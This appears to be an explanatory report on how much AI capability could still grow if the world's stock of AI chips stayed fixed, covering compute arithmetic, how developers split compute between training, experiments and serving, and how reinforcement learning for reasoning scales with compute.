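# How far AI could advance without new chips: reinforcement learning, inference compute, distillation and efficiency on fixed hardware

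## What fixed hardware means, and how an AI model uses computation

Large AI models run on specialized chips, mostly graphics processors and similar accelerators, that carry out huge numbers of simple arithmetic operations in parallel. Developers need these chips both to train models and to run them for users, and for more than a decade they have bought more and better ones each year. Because they also improved their training methods, data and software over the same period, it is hard to tell how much of the progress in AI depended on the chips. One way to study this is to suppose that no new AI chips arrived after today and ask what would still improve.

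Some real situations come close to that supposition. A war or natural disaster could cut off the supply of chips, export limits already keep the best ones from developers in some countries, and governments or companies might agree to stop adding chips in order to slow AI progress. The question also comes up in debates about AI systems that do AI research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, asks whether the loop of AI improving AI is strong enough to speed up while compute (the computation available) stays fixed. He thinks the loop looks stronger than he used to believe, but that a shortage of compute could still stall it.

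### Four meanings of "fixed"

"Fixed hardware" can mean different things. In the simplest case, the total number and quality of AI chips in use worldwide stay the same, and owners replace broken chips with equivalent ones. One developer can still gain computing power by renting chips that another gives up.

A constant stock of chips limits a single developer less than it would limit the whole world, because other developers keep making progress. The developer can read published methods, download released models, and train on the outputs of models it could not have built itself. The startup Magic is roughly in this position. Its *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) says that the company does not yet have 100,000 chips and that algorithmic efficiency is therefore its only way to compete.

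The number of chips can also grow while their quality stays the same, for example where an export rule caps the performance of each chip but not the quantity. Total computation then keeps rising, but each added chip needs as much power and floor space as the one before. The stock can shrink if chips fail and nobody can replace them. If, for illustration, 5 percent of the remaining chips failed each year, 77 percent would be left after five years, and developers would need to become about 30 percent more efficient to do the same amount of work.

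From here on, "fixed hardware" means a constant worldwide stock of chips, unless one of the other cases is specified. Software, data and methods can change.

Even then, a fixed stock of chips does not mean a fixed amount of computation for any one model. The unit of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. A chip has a speed in FLOP per second, and a training run has a total in FLOP. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, gives an example of how to get from one to the other:

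2,500 chip-days × 125 trillion FLOP per second × 0.3 × 86,400 seconds per day ≈ 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

The chip here is the V100, an older Nvidia model, and 125 trillion is its peak speed. The 0.3 is the utilization, the share of that peak a real workload achieves. With fixed hardware, the peak speed and the number of chips in the world can't change. A developer can still change the length of the run, the utilization, and the share of the world's chips used for the run. Running twice as long on the same chips at the same utilization gives twice the FLOP.

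### From pretraining to serving

A language model consists of a large set of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with input text. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then calculates from these tokens a probability for every token that might come next.

In pretraining, the developer shows the model an enormous body of text and, after each batch, adjusts the parameters so that the model assigns slightly higher probability to the tokens that came next. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) describes this as training a predictor, or equivalently a compressor, and holds that most other AI techniques only harness the intelligence it produces. The resulting base model can continue almost any text plausibly, but it is not much use as an assistant.

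Post-training is everything the developer does to the parameters after pretraining. It includes fine-tuning, in which the model imitates examples of good answers. A growing part of it is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers. The training then makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Researchers call each complete attempt a rollout. Developers use this kind of reinforcement learning to make reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer.

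The last stage is serving, when the parameters no longer change and the chips generate tokens for users. Computation at this stage is called test-time compute (or inference compute), and a developer can increase it without retraining by letting the model write more before it answers. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, writes that pretraining gives the model knowledge, post-training lets it access that knowledge, and the harness (the software that connects a finished model to tools and files) lets it apply the knowledge.

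Research experiments also use chips, and when hardware is fixed, they compete with training and serving for the same supply. The next section covers how developers divide it.

### What training and answering cost

Two rules of thumb cover most of the arithmetic. Write N for the number of parameters and D for the number of training tokens. Then

- training costs about 6 × N × D FLOP;
- generating text costs about 2 × N FLOP per token.

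The 2 counts the one multiplication and one addition that each parameter takes part in for every token that passes through the model. Training needs this forward pass and then a backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* shows that the backward pass contains two calculations, each the same size as the forward pass. For each layer, one finds how the error depends on the layer's parameters, and the other finds how it depends on the layer's inputs, which is needed to adjust the layer before it. Training therefore takes 2 + 4 = 6 operations per parameter per token.

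*Training LLaMA 3 on TPUs* calculates the computation needed to train LLaMA 3-70B, an open model that Meta released in 2024, with 70 billion parameters and about 15 trillion training tokens. Each token takes 6 × 70 billion = 420 billion FLOP, so the whole run takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The chip in the example, Google's TPU v5p, has a peak speed of 4.59 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Ten thousand of them at 40 percent utilization would need about 40 days.

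Generating one token with the finished model takes 140 billion FLOP, so a 500-token answer takes 7 × 10¹³. If the model first wrote 20,000 tokens of reasoning, the same answer would take 41 times as much computation. This is still tiny compared with training, but it recurs with every question. Pretraining takes 6 × N × D FLOP and each generated token takes 2 × N, so serving overtakes pretraining once the model has generated 3 × D tokens. That is three times as many as it trained on, or 45 trillion here. A service producing a trillion tokens a day would reach that total in a month and a half.

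Both rules are approximate because they ignore attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the earlier ones. Attention takes more computation as the text gets longer, so the rules underestimate the computation needed for very long inputs and very long reasoning. They also need a correction for mixture-of-experts models, which are divided into many sub-networks ("experts") and use only a few of them on any given token. Epoch AI counts only the active experts. A model with 400 billion parameters that activates 13 billion per token needs about as much computation per token as an ordinary model with 13 billion. This is one of the larger reductions in computation that developers have found without needing new chips, although all 400 billion parameters must still fit in the chips' memory.

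### Pretraining loss

Researchers need a way to measure what more computation, or better use of it, achieves. The oldest measure is pretraining loss, which is how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Raschka's example is the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate". If that probability is 50 percent, the loss on this token is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69; at 25 percent, it is about 1.39. The loss on a test text is the average over all its tokens, also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity.

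Loss became a policy question in November 2026, when Pachocki published OpenAI's figures (discussed in a later section) and proposed that developers use loss to inform shared safety standards. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026), describes the idea as a series of common limits. No company would cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a set milestone. Such a limit differs from fixed hardware, because developers could keep adding chips without crossing it, and loss could keep falling even if the number of chips stayed constant.

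Loss is a seriously incomplete measure of capability. Kaplan points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks it therefore misses at least half the picture (*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026). Loss also misses test-time compute. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026), a summary of Pachocki's post, reports that writing out a chain of reasoning does not reduce a model's perplexity.

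Comparisons between companies are also unreliable. Software that splits text into longer tokens produces fewer of them, each harder to predict, so the loss per token rises even if the model predicts the text equally well. Loss also depends on the test text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) notes that OpenAI's figures come from a fixed set of text from the company's own codebase, which outsiders do not have. Moreover, predicting text is only a proxy for performing tasks. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which would have infinite loss but could still be arbitrarily capable.

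### The capabilities index

The alternative is to test finished models on tasks. Single benchmarks wear out quickly, because once the best models score near 100 percent the test can no longer tell them apart. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, gets around this by joining many benchmarks into one scale, 41 of them by Epoch AI's count in mid-2026. The method comes from Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and resembles the way examiners compare students who sat different papers. It assumes that

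expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which is how sharply scores rise as capability passes the difficulty. (This D is unrelated to training tokens.) A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. Statistical software finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores at once.

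Epoch AI illustrates the slope with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. A model whose ECI rises from 140 to 150 should go from 39 to 59 percent on WeirdML, which has a shallow slope, and from 25 to 72 percent on ARC-AGI, which has a steeper one. So a large jump on one benchmark can reflect a fairly ordinary gain in general capability.

Epoch AI sets the scale arbitrarily by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and 150 to GPT-5 (August 2025). It scores the original GPT-4 (March 2023) at 126 and Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) at 162. Anthropic has its own version, AECI, which *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* describes as the same method with the company's internal benchmarks added. The two versions' scores are not directly comparable because the internal and public data overlap too little to link the scales.

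For the question of fixed hardware, the index's main gap is that it doesn't account for computation. Its only input is benchmark scores, so a gain from better methods looks the same as a gain from ten times the chips. GPT-5.5 scores 158.7, and GPT-5.5 Pro, the version that spends more computation on each answer, scores 161.7, but the index treats them as two models of different ability. Epoch AI lists other weaknesses: a highly specialized model can get a low score despite being excellent in its field, developers may report flattering results, and some train towards the benchmarks, which makes their models look more capable than they are.

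Comparing the two measures gives a rough idea of how much progress happens outside pretraining. Ivanov took 19 reasoning models with published parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fitted their ECI scores to the loss of the underlying base model and the release date. At constant loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half (52 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 35 to 75) of the 13.3 points a year that the best open models gained overall. Ivanov is unsure whether this carries over to the leading closed models. The result is also not a forecast for fixed hardware, because developers were not limited to a constant set of chips over those 18 months and could put more computation into post-training and longer answers.

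### Effective compute

Effective compute combines chips and methods in a single number. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines it as training compute multiplied by the gain in compute efficiency over a reference algorithm. If a new method matches the reference algorithm's result with a third of the FLOP, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP with that method counts as 3 × 10²⁵. On fixed hardware, training compute can grow only through longer runs, higher utilization or chips taken from other uses. Any further growth in effective compute has to come from efficiency.

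That second factor can be large. Magic reports matching the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese open model, with about 50 times fewer FLOP, for roughly half a million dollars. That is an efficiency multiplier of about 50, but only for one size of run and relative to DeepSeek's method. The definition assumes that an efficiency gain has the same multiplier at every scale, which Epoch AI warns is too simple because some improvements help more in larger runs. A developer with a constant stock of chips might therefore gain less from a new method than the reported multiplier. Epoch AI adds that existing estimates do not fully capture gains in post-training, because developers publish too little about how much computation it uses.

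## How a fixed compute budget is divided, and what shifting it can gain

A developer with a fixed number of chips has to take some from other uses to do a larger training run, so the possible gain depends on how it divides its compute now. Companies publish little about this. Most of the available figures come from financial documents and press reports, and are given in dollars rather than FLOP.

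### Where the compute goes now

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development (R&D) in 2024, and that only about a tenth of this went to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments (including trial runs to prepare for a final run), synthetic data (text that models generate for training), unreleased models and basic research.

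OpenAI does not seem to be unusual in spending a small share of its R&D compute budget on final training runs. Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the cost of these companies' final runs from the FLOP each model needed, the likely utilization and the hourly price of chips. By these estimates, final runs made up 22.6 percent of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, compared with 9.6 percent at OpenAI. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one video model, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without that model family, the share drops to about 12 percent, with a 90 percent interval of 6 to 24 percent. Experiments leave chips idle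 more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending.

The share of OpenAI's R&D compute spending that goes to final training runs may have fallen since. Epoch AI reports that this spending was on course to reach about $9 billion in 2025, while GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's.

Serving users takes a large but varying share of the compute budget. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's 2025 split at roughly half R&D and half serving, with more going to R&D the year before. For Anthropic in 2025, Epoch AI estimates about 60% for training and 40% for serving, based on press reports of $4.1 billion spent on training models and a profit margin that implies $2.7 billion spent on serving.

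Anthropic's S-1, the document a US company files before it sells shares to the public, is better evidence. It shows that most of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to R&D and less than a third to serving customers, according to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The split may have changed since then, because the bill for the third quarter alone was $9.9 billion, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*.

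There is less information on how labs divide the R&D share. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as one of three things the public should be able to track. The company's own snapshot covers one week, 13 to 20 July 2026. Research done by AI systems used about 12 percent of R&D compute that week and safety work about 6 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

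None of these breakdowns lists synthetic data separately. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* does, but only as a projection that a leading developer in 2027 will use 20 percent of its compute for synthetic data and 35 percent for experiments. The categories also overlap. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a standard for companies to disclose their compute use, and they need a special category for answers that a developer generates for customers and later trains on. They also count idle compute: spare chips, downtime, and new racks not yet in use.

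### Reallocation and efficiency gains

Developers can move compute from one use to another, but the size of the budget limits how much they can gain. If final training runs get a share *s* of the budget, a developer that stopped doing everything else could make them at most 1/*s* times larger. Efficiency gains let the same chips do more, and they can continue for as long as developers keep finding improvements.

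If OpenAI's R&D gets half of the company's compute (the 2025 figure) and final training runs get a tenth of that (the 2024 figure), final runs get 5 percent of the total, and reallocation could make them at most 20 times larger. The computation in the largest training runs has been growing four- to fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), so a 20-fold increase equals only about two years of growth at that rate.

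*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates that algorithms have become about 3.5 times more efficient each year. At that rate, efficiency gains would also reach a factor of 20 in about 2.4 years, and could continue after that. But experiment compute was growing quickly during the period the estimate covers, so the rate might be lower on fixed hardware.

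In the model that Whitfill and colleagues use, experiment compute determines how fast algorithmic efficiency improves. A developer that moved its experiment chips to a final training run would increase training compute once but slow every later efficiency gain.

Some efficiency gains have a ceiling too. A developer that achieves 40 percent utilization can gain at most a factor of 2.5 by raising it, since no workload can exceed 100 percent. The search for better algorithms and data has no obvious ceiling, and one improvement can build on another.

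### One million chips

Take a developer with one million chips comparable to the H100, an Nvidia chip with a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At 40 percent utilization they deliver

1,000,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP per day

or about 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP per year. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore take the whole stock about three days, and would use less than 1 percent of the year's computation.

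Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic was using the equivalent of 1.19 million H100s at the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 0.84 to 1.72 million. Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 Claude models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would typically use about 32,000 chips for three months. A million chips could do the same computation in three days, but nobody trains models that way. The other chips run experiments and serve users. A company's chips may also be of different kinds and spread across several sites. Anthropic, for example, rents Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs at several sites.

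Finishing a training run in three days would be difficult even with a million identical chips in one building, because training proceeds in steps and each step depends on the one before. Suppose the run covers 15 trillion tokens in batches of 15 million, which takes a million steps. To finish in three days, the chips would have to complete about four steps a second and combine their results after each one. Each chip's share of a step would be the work for 15 tokens, and the chips would spend most of their time waiting for each other. With 32,000 chips and three months, a step can take almost eight seconds, and each chip's share is the work for about 470 tokens. Larger batches would reduce the number of steps, but beyond a certain size, adding more text to a batch does little to improve what the model learns from it.

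These obstacles rule out the three-day run, but the developer could still train a model with ten times as much compute, 10²⁷ FLOP, by using 320,000 chips for three months. That would leave two thirds of its chips for other work. Data centers of about that size exist. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1, which xAI built in Memphis, has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. Another tenfold increase, to 10²⁸ FLOP, would be much harder because it would take all one million chips for more than nine months.

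Training a larger model also increases the computation needed to run it afterward. If the developer uses ten times as much training computation by increasing both the parameters and the training tokens by a factor of about 3.2, the finished model needs about 3.2 times as much computation to generate each token. The same chips can then serve less than a third as many tokens, unless the developer shrinks the model by distillation.

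### Cutting off free users

A developer could stop serving its free users and use the freed chips to train a larger model. That model may well be better, but the developer can only do this once. Even if it also cut off paying customers, its R&D compute would only double if it had been splitting compute evenly between serving and R&D, as OpenAI does. At Anthropic, where serving takes less than a third, R&D compute would grow by about half at most, assuming R&D already gets nearly all the rest.

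Doubling R&D compute while research labor stays the same would make software progress about 37 percent faster, according to the model in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026). In that model, the pace of software progress is proportional to R&D compute raised to the power 0.45 times research labor raised to the power 0.55.

In practice the developer would get less than this. Cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft also serve OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to their own customers, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that the developer may not control those chips and so could not move them to research. Paying customers also fund the rest of the budget. Dina reports that Anthropic spent 58 percent of its revenue on compute in the third quarter of 2026 and bought about half of this compute under short-term commitments. If Anthropic gave up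 the revenue, it could soon lose many of the chips it wanted to train on.

Some changes that seem to take computation away from users are efficiency gains, because nobody receives less than before. If a developer moves its free users to a smaller model that answers just as well with a third of the computation, two thirds of those chips become available for other work. Developers can also train when users need fewer chips. Anthropic has capped usage during peak hours, and a source told Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) that the company schedules training around those hours. The cap takes something from users, but training at night on chips that would otherwise be idle does not. The number of idle hours limits how much a developer can gain this way.

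### Pooling the chips of several companies

Epoch AI's median estimates for five leading developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI) add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A joint project using all of this compute would have had about 3.5 times as much as OpenAI alone. The world had roughly 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents in operation, so a project that took over every AI chip would have had only seven to nine times as much compute as OpenAI.

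Pooling chips is as good as new hardware for the company that receives them, but worldwide it only reallocates existing chips. This already happens on a smaller scale. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of a second site from xAI for up to $15 billion a year.

Combining five companies' chips in a single training run would be difficult because the chips are of different makes and sit in distant data centers, connected by links much slower than those inside a building. It would be easier for the project to use its largest site for the training run and move experiments and users to other sites. Those sites could also generate synthetic data or reinforcement learning rollouts, which requires much less communication between chips than pretraining.

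Companies could also get more new knowledge from the same chips by sharing their results, since competing developers presumably repeat many of each other's experiments in secret. This would be a one-time efficiency gain, and its size is hard to estimate. Denain and Wu reason that companies that can copy the leaders should need fewer experiments and so spend a larger share of R&D compute on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction and Z.ai does not, but Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the matter.

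### Training for two years

A two-year run gives eight times as much computation as a three-month run on the same chips. Although it never occupies more chips than the shorter run, it also reallocates compute from later models to the current one, because the chips could have trained seven more models in that time.

It is also often a bad bargain, because a developer that starts later can use better methods. Suppose algorithms become 3.5 times more efficient each year, and a run has to keep the methods it started with. Compare two runs on the same chips that both finish two years from now, measuring effective compute in years of work with today's methods:

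- a two-year run that starts today delivers 2;
- a three-month run that starts in 21 months delivers 0.25 × 3.5^1.75 ≈ 2.2.

The short run delivers slightly more effective compute and leaves the chips free for the first 21 months. In general, a run of *L* years that must end at a set date delivers effective compute proportional to *L* × 3.5^(−*L*), which is largest when *L* = 1/ln 3.5, or about 0.8 years. Runs of nine or ten months would therefore deliver about 60 percent more effective compute than three-month runs, but there is no reason to make them much longer than that.

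The best length for a training run increases if algorithms improve more slowly. If they improve 1.5 times a year, it is 1/ln 1.5, or about two and a half years. If fixed hardware slowed down research, very long runs would start to make sense. They would also make sense sooner if developers could adopt new methods partway through, which they can partly do by changing the training data or continuing from an existing base model.

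## Reinforcement learning for reasoning and how its gains grow with compute

After 2024, developers expanded reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards faster than any other part of training. It initially used so little compute that they could scale it up many times without needing noticeably more chips. How much more it can improve models on fixed hardware depends on how its gains grow with compute and what share of training compute it already uses.

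### The training loop

R1-Zero is a well-documented example. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained it from an existing base model with reinforcement learning alone. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describes a loop with four steps:

1. The software picks 32 problems with known answers, and the model writes 16 rollouts for each, 512 in all.
2. A program checks every rollout. For mathematics it compares the final answer with the known one, and for code it runs tests. A second reward of equal weight depends on whether the model put its reasoning between the required markers.
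3. The software compares each rollout's reward with the average for the same problem. The result is the rollout's advantage.
4. The software adjusts the parameters so that the text of above-average rollouts becomes more likely and the text of below-average ones less likely.

DeepSeek repeated this 10,400 times. On AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, the share of problems the model solved in a single attempt rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its answers also became much longer, although the reward did not depend on length.

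The method is called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, because it judges each rollout only against others in its group:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem and two are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. Training therefore gives three times as much weight to making each correct attempt more likely as to making each wrong one less likely. If seven of the eight had been correct, each correct attempt would have got an advantage of +0.38 and the wrong one −2.65.

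If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. This happens often when problems are too hard or too easy. A model with a 1 percent chance of success on each attempt fails all eight 92 percent of the time.

GRPO has a safeguard against changing the model too abruptly. DeepSeek generated 8,192 rollouts at a time and used them for 16 successive updates, so most updates relied on text from a slightly older version of the model. GRPO multiplies each advantage by the text's probability under the current parameters divided by its probability under the older ones, and it limits how far this ratio can push the update. PPO, an older method, needs a second model to predict rewards. GRPO saves memory by using the group average instead, as *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025) explains.

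### The cost of a rollout and what the model learns from it

Generation takes up a larger share of chip time than of FLOP. By the earlier rules of thumb, writing a token takes about 2 × N FLOP and training on it takes another 6 × N. But the model writes one token at a time, and the chips have to read the parameters from memory again for each token, so much of their arithmetic capacity sits idle. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes 5 to 20 percent utilization for reinforcement learning, compared with 15 to 35 percent for pretraining.

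If, for illustration, chips reach 5 percent of their peak speed while generating and 30 percent while updating, a token takes 2/0.05 = 40 units of chip time to write and 6/0.3 = 20 to train on. Generation then accounts for two thirds of the chip time. Its share rises when the software discards groups of rollouts with no useful signal, because generating them has already used chip time. But generation does not need the most powerful chips, so developers can move it to weaker ones.

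Checking is a third use of compute, and it can be a large one when another model does it. In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, Wilhelm (2026) separates the three uses and points out that the same compute budget allows fewer rollouts or updates if the model is larger.

The model gets very little information from all this computation. A rollout of 10,000 tokens ends in a pass or a fail. At a 25 percent success rate, that result carries about 0.8 bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. In pretraining, every token tests the model's prediction. At a loss of 1.0 nats per token, 10,000 tokens of text carry about 14,400 bits, or roughly 18,000 times as much. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, similarly puts the information per FLOP in reinforcement learning at less than a ten-thousandth of that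 in pretraining. The ratio overstates the difference in usefulness, because many of the bits in ordinary text concern word choice and stray facts, while a rollout's result concerns whether the model can do the task.

Longer tasks make this worse. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains its Composer models on rollouts of up to hundreds of thousands of tokens. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* (2026), one faulty tool call among hundreds barely affects the final reward, so the model gets almost no signal to avoid it. To fix this, Cursor inserts a short hint at the point of the mistake, checks how the hint changes the model's token probabilities, and trains the model to produce those probabilities without the hint. This gives feedback on individual tokens, but someone has to know which mistakes to target.

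### The ScaleRL curve

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how results improve with reinforcement learning compute. Most of their experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters and a collection of 53,000 mathematics problems, of which they held back 1,000 for testing. They found that the pass rate on the held-back problems follows an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

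R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. The other three numbers describe the training method:

- A is the ceiling, the pass rate that the curve approaches with unlimited compute.
- C_mid is the midpoint, the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain.
- B is the steepness. With B = 2, close to the value in several of the 16,000-hour runs, the model has made 90 percent of its gain at three times the midpoint and 99 percent at ten times. With B = 1 it would have made 75 and 91 percent.

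Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their largest run and correctly forecast the result at 100,000. A developer with fixed hardware can use such fits to compare methods in short runs and reserve the long run for the best one. Scores from short runs alone can mislead, because some methods that lead early have lower ceilings.

Khatri and colleagues then changed one design choice at a time:

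| Design choice | Effect in separate tests |
|---|---|
| 32-bit precision in the model's last layer | Raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Newer update formulas (CISPO, GSPO) in place of an older one (DAPO) | Raised the ceiling by a large margin |
| Larger batches | Slower start, higher ceiling |
| Rollouts of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | Slower start, higher ceiling |
| A larger, mixture-of-experts model | Much higher ceiling; passed the smaller model's result with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute |
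| Generating rollouts continuously while other chips update the model | Similar ceiling, reached with less compute |
| Different ways of scaling the advantages | Little difference |

The software that generates text and the software that trains on it calculate slightly different probabilities, which distorts the ratio in the update. The precision fix reduces this mismatch. If the fitted curves are right, the model could not have passed 0.52 without the fix, however much compute was added.

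The line between choices that affect the ceiling and those that affect only efficiency is less clear than it looks in the table. Khatri and colleagues combined the best options into a recipe called ScaleRL, then removed them one by one. Most versions reached nearly the same ceiling and differed mainly in efficiency. For instance, the precision fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model once the other improvements were in place, though it still helped the larger one. They also say the choice and order of training problems mainly affect efficiency, but in a separate test, dropping problems the model already solved at least 90 percent of the time raised the ceiling.

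These ceilings apply to one model and one collection of problems. Most of the runs used additional compute to repeat the same problems, so the ceilings are probably due in part to a shortage of new problems. The runs were also small by the standards of the leading developers, since a million chips deliver 100,000 GPU-hours in six minutes.

### Dividing the compute

A developer also has to decide how to use a given number of rollouts. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, break the total into three factors:

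total rollouts = problems per batch × rollouts per problem × update steps

In experiments on three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, the best number of rollouts per problem rose with the compute budget and then leveled off. On problems the base model solved in 30 to 60 percent of attempts, this number leveled off at around 512, and using up to 2,048 brought no further gain. On problems the model almost never solved, it leveled off sooner. The number of problems per batch mattered little within a broad range.

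More rollouts help with hard problems because they make it more likely that at least one succeeds. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance, eight attempts produce a success 8 percent of the time, and 512 attempts do so more than 99 percent of the time. On easier problems, more rollouts mostly help the model solve them more reliably. Khatri and colleagues saw almost no effect from changing the number of rollouts, but they tried only 8 to 32 and held the total batch constant. Cheng, Xie and colleagues expect the gains to level off for any fixed base model and set of problems, so a developer with a larger budget eventually needs new problems or a better base model.

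How to divide compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning is harder to study, because it takes many full training runs. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models on human chess games, then trained them on puzzles with reinforcement learning. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from 5 to 32 percent as the total budget grew. At small budgets, the pretrained model was too weak to gain much from reinforcement learning.

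That trend may not continue forever. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) derives the best split mathematically for a much simpler kind of model. In that model, reinforcement learning's share first rises with the budget and then falls, and pretraining gets the largest share. Neither result is strong evidence about the right split for a leading language model, but together they give reason to doubt that reinforcement learning should take an ever larger share of the budget.

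### A straight line or an S-curve

Some researchers fit a simpler formula in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. Shen and colleagues use it because their runs are too short to show where a ceiling might be. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports the same log-linear pattern for a commercial model, with compute measured in training steps. It also shows accuracy rising on tasks that were not in the training data.

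The straight line and the S-curve nearly coincide in the middle of the S-curve, so a good fit there cannot show which is right. They differ only in what they predict for further training, which is what a developer needs to know when deciding whether to put more of a fixed stock of chips into reinforcement learning. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested both by fitting them to the first 200 steps of two runs and extrapolating to step 350, at nearly twice the compute. The run trained on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the run trained on mathematics and code began to level off and was better predicted by the S-curve. Twice the compute is a short extrapolation, so the mathematics-only run may also level off with more compute.

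### The convergence argument

In 2025, Josh You of Epoch AI argued that the compute used for reinforcement learning could not keep growing at its early pace. OpenAI had used ten times as much for its reasoning model o3 as for o1, released four months earlier, while the total compute in the largest training runs was growing only about fourfold a year. Reinforcement learning can grow faster than the total only until it makes up most of that total. Josh You expected it to reach that point within about a year if it already used more than a thousandth of the compute of the largest training runs, and thought that progress in reasoning might slow afterward.

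The arithmetic is easiest to see for a model whose reinforcement learning is 1 percent of its training cost, with pretraining held constant:

| Reinforcement learning multiplied by | Total training cost | Share of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1% |
| 10 | 1.09 | 9% |
| 100 | 1.99 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 10.99 | 91% |

The first tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raises total training compute by 9 percent, and the second brings it to about twice the original. At the pace from o1 to o3, a developer would make both increases in eight months. The third brings the total to 11 times the original. The limit is tighter on fixed hardware than the one Josh You described, because total compute no longer grows fourfold a year. A developer would have to take the chips for the third increase from pretraining, experiments or serving users.

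You's main evidence for the starting point was his colleague Ege Erdil's estimate that DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP of reinforcement learning, or 20 percent of its pretraining compute. That estimate now looks at least ten times too high. Khatri and colleagues cite DeepSeek's figure of 100,000 H800 chip-hours for R1-Zero, or 3.75 percent of pretraining. Even at full 16-bit speed, the chips could have done at most 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP in that time.

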